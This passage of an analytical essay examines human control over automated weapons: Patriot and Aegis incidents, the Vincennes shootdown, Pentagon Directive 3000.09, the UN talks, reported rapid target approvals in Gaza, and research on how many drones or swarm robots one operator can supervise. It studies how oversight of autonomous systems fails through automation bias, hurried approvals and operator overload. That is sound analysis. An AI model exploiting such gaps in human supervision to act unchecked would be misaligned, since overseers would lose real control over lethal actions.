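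Hawley gave Scharre several reasons for the gap. The Navy spent heavily on training after a disaster in 1988, and its senior Aegis officers were "absolutely paranoid" about another. Aegis crews use their system every day on deployed ships and so find out how good they are. The Army judged Patriot commanders partly by how many trained crews they had ready, which gave the commanders a reason not to make training too hard.

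Still, technology and circumstances explain more of the difference than Scharre acknowledges. Aegis offers several degrees of automation, while Patriot had only two modes, which differed greatly. A ship's team sits together in one room, but Patriot's tactical director had to know the settings of batteries elsewhere. The Patriot record comes from a month of war with some 41,000 sorties, whereas Aegis ships spent most of the period in peacetime operations. Scharre concedes that crews may not keep good peacetime habits in combat.

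Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no similar Aegis accident for nearly thirty years. Since then, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, has shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the shootdown. This supports Scharre's view that training matters, but also suggests the Navy's careful habits were less secure than they looked.

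### The Vincennes: the crew decided, and the computer had the right data

The disaster that worried the Navy's officers happened on 3 July 1988. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

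Aegis recorded the aircraft's movements and the buttons that operators pressed. This let the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compare what the computer held with what the crew believed:

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
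| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

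The airliner climbed throughout and sent only the ordinary code air traffic control had assigned it. The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off and left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators found no F-14 that took off at about the same time as the airliner, although Scharre writes that the crew confused the airliner with one. The next aircraft to leave was a transport plane, which took off at about the moment the Vincennes fired.

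The investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. One operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting, although his own console showed it climbing. He may have mixed up range and altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress is so sure of what is happening that they unconsciously distort evidence against it. The crew also took the aircraft's failure to answer repeated warnings as a sign of hostility, but some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the pilots were probably too busy with take-off to monitor the civilian one.

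Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment around the control room. The large screen in front of him could not show altitude. When an officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Otherwise he depended on his senior air-warfare officer. That officer, who later said he "had no reason to doubt" the operators, passed on their report of a descent without looking at his own console.

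Rogers commanded by negation, an arrangement in which subordinates carry on unless the captain objects. The missiles could not be launched without his decision, so the launch was human-in-the-loop, but he based that decision on information that reached him by exception. Anyone who approves actions based on someone else's summary is in the same position.

The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, noted that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship. Two of his sailors remembered identifying it as an Iranian airliner and telling an officer, who did not recall this. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides and the Sides was not in a gunfight. But it shows that people could read the data correctly when they had less to do.

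Scharre treats the Vincennes as the opposite of the Patriot cases, and suggests that more automation might have saved the airliner. The investigators thought something similar, that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source. The rule for fast, high-flying aircraft would certainly have excluded an airliner at 380 knots. But people write these rules and can make them too broad, which is partly why the Tornado crew died. The operator who labelled the airliner "assumed enemy" was following a standing order that applied to every aircraft leaving Iran, and an automatic system using that order as its criterion would have been no safer.

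The investigators concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and the Pentagon cleared him and his crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was still faulted for not adequately checking what he told Rogers.

Authority over the shot was therefore not enough to prevent either disaster, and neither was extra time. Rogers gained more than a minute by holding fire at 20 miles, but nobody used it to read the altitude from a console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have used their minute to wait for the track to change. Both responses were simple, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the software, and Rogers's officers had learned to trust one another's reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that air-warfare officers confirm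 any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire, and that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Those changes would leave the captain's authority as it was but make him more likely to act on correct information.

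## United States policy on autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09

Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself, but American policy does not require a person to do that for every shot. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and did not substantially revise until January 2023. Paul Scharre, who watched the Aegis demonstration, led the group that drafted the original, and he later annotated the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

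The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let both the commander who sends a weapon and the person who operates it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice, the requirement varies with the kind of weapon.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what it attacks. This is management by consent, although one approval can cover several targets. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

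Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Those tactics can fail, as when the Patriot interceptor that killed Lieutenant White switched on its seeker where a missile was supposed to be and found his aircraft instead.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which is management by exception. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special mode work this way.

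An autonomous weapon without a supervisor depends on limits set in advance. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. The refund shop's ceiling is also a limit set in advance.

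The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Why nobody has to approve each shot

The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment applies to a weapon's design. It covers commanders as well as operators, and the use of force in general, so a commander can satisfy it by deciding where, when and why to send the weapon. A US government white paper of August 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term, since the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

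Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not contain that phrase. It defines weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator and sets out how to get them approved. The official's statement is true only if "the loop" includes the order to launch.

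The directive forbids no type of weapon, but a military service that wants an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

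Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, and that attack only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment in order to defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

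A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would fit the second group. Patriot's failures in 2003 are a reason to doubt that supervised defence is the safe case, although exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. The group for drones and uncrewed vessels is wide because the attack does not have to be fast or large. A crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment.

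The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement to the directive (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The directive therefore does not cover a fleet of software agents that attacks computer networks, however few people supervise it.

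The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not lift the general requirement for human judgment or for testing. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

The think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the old review was so demanding that no part of the department had attempted it. Lawfare reported that some leaders inside the department mistook the review for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, while people outside misread the policy in other ways. The revised directive added a flowchart and a working group to advise on the process. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it imposed no major new limits and turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. That is why Harvard Law School International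 Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop.

### Where people make the decisions

Suppose a commander orders twenty drones to search a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any ship that uses a particular military radar. Nobody will approve the individual attacks, but under the directive, people will have made many decisions before the drones take off.

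Engineers chose which radar signals the drones respond to and how an operator can switch them off. Testers tried the drones against opponents using realistic countermeasures, and would have to test them again if the software changed. Senior officials approved the drones for certain missions, surroundings and targets, and commanders may not use them outside those limits. The rules of engagement restrict what the force may attack. The commander then chose the stretch of sea, the two-hour period and the type of ship, and had to do so with care and within the law of war.

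Some of these requirements address faults that caused earlier accidents. The weapon's controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. In April 2003, a Patriot tactical director didn't have that information in mind when he ordered launchers to ready status.

A policy that relies on decisions made during design and testing works only if people design and test the weapons properly. An October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog gave some reason to doubt that they do. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The administration also asked Congress to cut by two-thirds the budget of the office that oversees operational testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel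 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Is an order given hours earlier still command?

People who defend this arrangement argue that the commander's order is the decision that matters most. An officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't choose each vehicle it will hit, and a crew may launch a cruise missile hours before it arrives, but the law still holds them responsible. Defenders say a commander who knows the weapon, the area and the likely traffic has exercised more judgment than a tired operator who presses "approve" on a symbol. The Vincennes case supports their argument, since Rogers had full authority over the shot and fired on the basis of false information.

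Advocates of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, reply that this kind of authority gives the commander too little control. A cruise missile's crew knows what the missile is going to hit, but the commander of the twenty drones knows only a description, which the drones will apply to ships the commander has never seen. The law of war requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. These judgments depend on the situation when the weapon strikes. By then, a crew may have surrendered or a hospital ship may have moved alongside.

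Much depends on how far the situation can change after the order. Suppose the commander has checked the area and found no civilian ship that the drones could mistake for a target, but such ships enter at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 18% during a two-hour search, but only about 2.5% during a 15-minute search. Tight limits therefore make it more likely that the commander's assessment stays accurate throughout the search. They help less when the commander oversees a fleet, because the risk grows with the number of searches. If the commander gives the same two-hour order for twenty separate areas, the chance that a civilian ship enters at least one of them is about 98%.

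The directive sets no maximum time or area. It requires only that the weapon stay within what the commander and operator intended, so a weapon could operate for a month over a whole province if that was what they intended. The commander would then have about as much control over each attack as the shop's employee would have over each refund if the ceiling were a million euros. The critics are right that the directive permits command in name only, but this supports stricter limits at least as much as it supports requiring approval for each shot.

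Some critics accept this. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of use. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks and wants a treaty. Critics therefore disagree with the Pentagon largely about whether limits should be specific and binding, and whether a machine may select people as targets.

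### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed these questions in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. They have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

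The Harvard clinic named ten countries, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, that were investing heavily in the technology and had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding agreement. In February 2023 the United States instead proposed a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

Later that year, the members of the convention told their expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold its own consultations, which took place in New York the following May. There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, so any limits on how American forces use them come from the general law of war and from American law and policy.

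### Approving targets in 20 seconds

If an order given in advance provides too little human control, a person could instead approve every target. A disputed account from Gaza suggests that this check can become less effective when there are many targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

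The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The officers were anonymous, and the military has an interest in denying their account. The two versions conflict directly on what the software did. They conflict less on the reviews, because a rule can require an independent examination and the people applying it can still spend only 20 seconds. Only the military's records could show how long the reviews took.

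Reviews might become so short because there are so many names to check. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes, and checking only each person's sex would catch only the women listed by mistake.

The same arrangement in an American unit would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an operator selects each target. The directive specifically allows such systems to find potential targets, present them to operators and rank the targets that operators select. The arrangement would therefore be exempt from senior review, while the twenty drones over the sea would need two rounds of approval. The general requirement for appropriate human judgment would still apply, but the directive sets no minimum time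 per decision and no maximum number of decisions per hour.

NOTUS reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, since many people may have worked in parallel and planned some of the attacks beforehand. Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated data will not catch that kind of error, even with ten minutes for the review.

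### The directive at the end of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the January 2023 text in force. The public might not learn of a change immediately, because the law only requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

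Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that makes the United States lose access to foreign bases. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions about force.

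The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something close to that in June. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and stop them. It would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

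Mandatory supervision would be a big change because the directive currently allows weapons that nobody supervises after launch. One reason to want such weapons is that an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator. If supervision were mandatory, a weapon that lost its link would have to stop, since continuing unsupervised would violate the rule.

Analysts also disagreed that summer over what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that people still take "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving to software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. It proposed counting such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published in July,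 agreed that there was a gap because the term had no agreed meaning, but preferred updating the existing definitions to writing new ones.

Extending the definition to software makes sense for fleets, where one program may direct hundreds of machines. It would not solve the problem of hurried approvals, because a program that proposes targets for a person to accept does not act without further intervention. Such a program would remain outside the proposed definition however quickly the person approves them. CSIS also wanted the directive to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a death, a much broader category that would probably include such a program.

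The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) described as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The headquarters does not formally exist yet. The target date is 1 October 2027, and the department plans to ask Congress for the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent also obtained a memo of 30 November that set a deadline of 7 January for nominating the command's first permanent commander (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

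The directive does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise, and neither the reported plans for the command nor Liang's account of the Senate bill mentions a ratio of weapons to operators. One could try to derive a limit from the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If an operator needs 30 seconds to understand each engagement and has a minute to stop it, they can handle two that begin together, but not twenty. On that reading, a weapon in a group of twenty would no longer be operator-supervised and would lose its exemption from senior review.

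The wording only weakly supports this, because the definition concerns what designers built the weapon to allow. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include the number of weapons per operator, so a unit could apparently go from one to fifty without another review.

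In Ukraine, a single strike by a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including the pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. The new command's mission is to build unmanned forces that are "scalable" and "cost-effective", which will be difficult if every drone needs a crew of that size.

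## How many robots can one operator supervise? Experiments with drones and swarms

The directive leaves military units to work out how many drones one person can supervise. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have tried to calculate this number, called the fan-out, and to measure it in simulators and field trials. Their answers range from one vehicle to more than a hundred. Much of this variation comes from differences in the operator's task, since steering a drone around a threat takes far more attention than telling a group of drones to search a building.

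### The fan-out formula

The calculation starts with how long an operator can ignore a robot. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that drives in the direction its user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

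Suppose a robot works well alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. It takes up 3 minutes in every 33, or one eleventh of the operator's time, so one operator could in principle supervise 11 such robots. In general, a robot with neglect time *NT* and interaction time *IT* takes up a share *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*) of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

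The "plus one" is the robot that the operator is helping while the other ten work.

Designers can raise this number without getting more work done. A robot that drives at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so its neglect time doubles, but it covers no more ground. A more capable robot may work alone for longer but need such elaborate instructions that the operator gains nothing. Neglect time also depends on the operator, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

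Interaction time is harder to determine. The operator has to choose which robot to help, find out what has happened to it, decide what it should do, and translate that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows. They thought finding out what has happened to each robot would probably limit fan-out the most, however capable the robots became. If help takes 3 minutes with one robot but 5 minutes with a large group, the limit in the example falls from 11 to 7.

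Most of this work is thinking, which nobody can time with a stopwatch. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggested measuring fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, and then calculating the interaction time from the result. Olsen and Wood later developed this method in *Fan-out*. If each robot has a neglect time of 30 minutes and performance stops improving after the sixth robot, each interaction must take about 6 minutes, even if the operator spends only 3 of them at the controls.

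### What the average hides

An operator can supervise 11 robots in this example only if the robots need help one after another, and even then the operator is always busy. Suppose instead that each robot asks for help at random, twice an hour on average, and that each request takes 3 minutes on average. One operator can then serve 20 requests an hour. In a simple queue with random arrivals and service times, the mean time from request to resolution with *N* robots is 1/(20 − 2*N*) hours. That is 6 minutes with five robots, 15 minutes with eight and 30 minutes with nine. With ten robots, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

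This is only an approximation, because a robot that is waiting for help stops asking for more. Allowing for that makes a large difference near the limit:

| Robots | Minutes to resolution, simple queue | Minutes to resolution if waiting robots stop asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 15 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 30 | 7.1 |
| 11 | no limit | 9.4 |

In the second calculation, the queue stays short only because idle robots make no requests. About eight of 11 robots are working at any moment, compared with about ten of 20, so nine more robots add fewer than two working ones.

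The simple queue fits the refund desk better, because customers keep complaining no matter how many others are waiting. Neither version covers requests with a common cause, as when a 2025 power cut in San Francisco left many driverless taxis needing help at the same time.

Operators also need some idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies that found performance falls markedly when people are busy more than 70% of the time. If each robot makes two requests an hour and each request takes three minutes to handle, an operator reaches 70% with seven robots.

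### Drones that nobody noticed were in trouble

In both queues, the operator is assumed to know which robots are waiting. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested what happens when the operator has to notice that a robot needs attention. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators dealt with surprises such as new threats and cancelled targets, and answered a commander's questions by text message. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 surprises and one with 13.

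Cummings and Mitchell separated three kinds of delay. Once operators had selected a drone in trouble, they took 82 seconds on average to work out and send a solution. Drones that queued behind another drone waited 35 seconds. The longest delays by far averaged 264 seconds and occurred when a drone needed attention but the operator was doing nothing about it or anything else. For example, some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger zone.

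They added this lost time to the formula as *WT*, the time a robot spends waiting for the operator to notice it or get to it. Fan-out then becomes *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1. With 30 minutes of neglect time, 3 minutes of interaction and 3 minutes of waiting, the limit drops from 11 robots to 6. In their own data, including the delays cut the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator.

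The average delays don't show how differently operators coped. When the work became too much, some temporarily ignored part of the fleet. One of them concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another operator tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for almost five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger zone. Two cases prove little, but deliberately letting some machines wait seems better than slightly neglecting all of them, though only if those machines can wait safely.

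### Consent and exception in the simulator

The same experiment compared four designs, with three people using each. The first showed the drones' schedules as a table and the second as a timeline. The third added forecasts of busy periods and suggested changes, such as delaying a strike. The fourth used management by exception, arming and firing the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

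In the busier session, the operators who had forecasts and suggestions did worst. Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that these operators kept asking to delay strikes to smooth out a busy period that might never come, and neglected the drones that needed attention now. Under pressure, they treated a forecast for 15 minutes ahead as if it were as certain as one for the next five.

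Cummings and Mitchell treat the third design as the closest to management by consent, and contrast its poor result with an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues. In that study, people supervising up to four drones did better with management by consent than with management by exception or manual control, although a follow-up found no difference. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the third design distracted people by repeatedly proposing improvements to the schedule, which is different from requesting permission to fire.

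Management by exception scored about as well overall as the table and the plain timeline. But operators across the experiment let drones destroy eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session, and this happened more often under management by exception than with either the plain timeline or the forecasts. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the earlier evidence on automation bias. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may be unsuitable when a mistaken action would have very serious consequences.

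Requiring the operator's consent has the same weakness when the machine is usually right. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which operators approved or rejected attack plans for four, six or eight drones. The operators got used to accepting the plans automatically and approved more attacks on things that were not targets.

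A review of nine studies suggests that the number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends less on the choice between management by consent and management by exception than on which jobs the machine takes over. The review divided the work into flying, navigating and managing the mission. Every study automated the flying. Operators who also had to help with navigation and approve mission decisions managed about four or five vehicles. The review attributes the increase to between eight and 12 vehicles to management by exception.

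The largest number in the review's table is 12 Tomahawk missiles supervised by one person. The missiles flew and navigated without help, and the review classed their mission decisions as management by consent, in which the system acts only with the person's approval. So a person can keep the decisions about targets and still supervise a dozen machines, provided that the machines rarely need anything else. These numbers are rough, because the review assigned the classes after the studies were done, all the studies used simulators, and most judged success by expert opinion. A more exact estimate, which penalized missed targets and delays, put the best number of attack drones per person at two to four, with performance clearly declining beyond about five.

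### OFFSET: one commander, a hundred vehicles

Between those studies and 2021, the number of vehicles per person rose more than tenfold. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran a programme called Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) that aimed to have large groups of small drones and ground robots search mock towns at army training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the final trial of RISE, one of the programme's systems, which tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

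The best data on the commander come from another team's final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their commander stood in a room without a view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with a symbol for each machine.

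Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. In the first phase, drones might photograph the outside of every building, and in the next, a group might search the building where they had found a clue. The commander started each phase by sending a signal. To respond to events, the commander could also order what the team called a tactic, such as "surveil this building", and software then chose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, swapped places when batteries ran low, and flew home when they finished. Oregon State University quoted Julie Adams, who led the study, comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

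The commander controlled the plan through advance limits and consent, and supervised the levels below it by exception. If the commander did nothing, a phase that needed a signal would not begin, but drones already in the air would carry on with their tasks. Nobody approved their individual movements.

To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a microphone to record speech and a chest strap to record heart rate, breathing and posture, and put a noise meter on the table. Every five seconds, a program combined these readings into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were mostly lower than the program's.

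The overloads came in clusters. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving in front of visitors, and 16% of the scores during the visit were overloads. The commander had to free drones that were blocking one another, find out which ones the simulated enemy had disabled, and send out more, at one point issuing 14 tactics in about a minute. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5%. The longest overload of the trial lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing.

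The 3% average is therefore less reassuring, because a supervisor matters most when things go wrong. The measurements were also shaky. The program had learned from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers had to estimate visual workload from a model because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset. Stress also raises heart rate, so some of the overload measured in front of the visitors may have been nerves. Most importantly, the study measured how hard the commanders worked but did not count the problems they missed, and missed problems had caused the longest delays in the simulator.

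The headline number also needs qualifying. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated and never got blocked. The largest shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground and ran the network. Coded markers stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, so the software could look up what each drone had found, whereas on a real street someone would have to decide whether a person in a doorway is a fighter.

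The trial still supports the narrower conclusion that a trained person can direct about a hundred machines for a couple of hours, without being overloaded for most of that time, if the machines operate mostly on their own and the person does not control them one by one.

### Why groups and plans take less effort

That last condition failed in one shift, when real and simulated drones were mixed together and the software could not be trusted to choose between them. One commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could send a real one up near the safety crew, and felt "red lined" in such periods. Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles added to their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone.

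Suppose 100 drones each need a new order every ten minutes, and an order takes one minute to give. If the operator handles each drone separately, the orders take 600 minutes of work every hour. If the operator commands five groups instead, they take 30 minutes. The operator's workload then depends on the number of groups, and a group of 40 needs no more orders than a group of 20.

Grouping drones does not reduce the time spent on individual problems in the same way. If each drone gets into trouble once in 20 hours and needs 3 minutes of help, 100 drones add 15 minutes of work an hour to the 30 minutes spent on orders, for a total of 45. Doubling the fleet within the same five groups leaves orders at 30 minutes but raises the time spent on problems to 30 minutes, so the operator has no time left. Under command by group, the number of drones one operator can supervise is therefore limited by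 how often individual drones fail.

Crowding can make failures more frequent as the fleet grows. OFFSET aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area. Brown (2023) notes in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the launch zone grew with each exercise, but not necessarily enough to give each vehicle more room. The fan-out formula treats robots as independent, which is wrong for a hundred drones over one car park.

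Commanding by plan also concentrates the risk, because a mistake in one decision affects everything it covers, as with the refund shop's ceiling. One commander said the prepared plans took little effort, but anxiety was high at the start because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The commander also could not easily change a plan during the mission and had to respond to surprises with separate orders.

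Software agents can also save the operator's time by looking for answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or work on other parts of the task. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. This would help with the kind of queue Anthropic's staff faced in 2026, when many agents were waiting for the same people.

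Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer next, because each answer delays all the others. An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask early, since it loses nothing while it waits. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 made-up cases with three or four tasks, it reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it leaves out the mistaken approvals by tired operators that worry Mitchell and her colleagues.

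### When the operator sees only a summary

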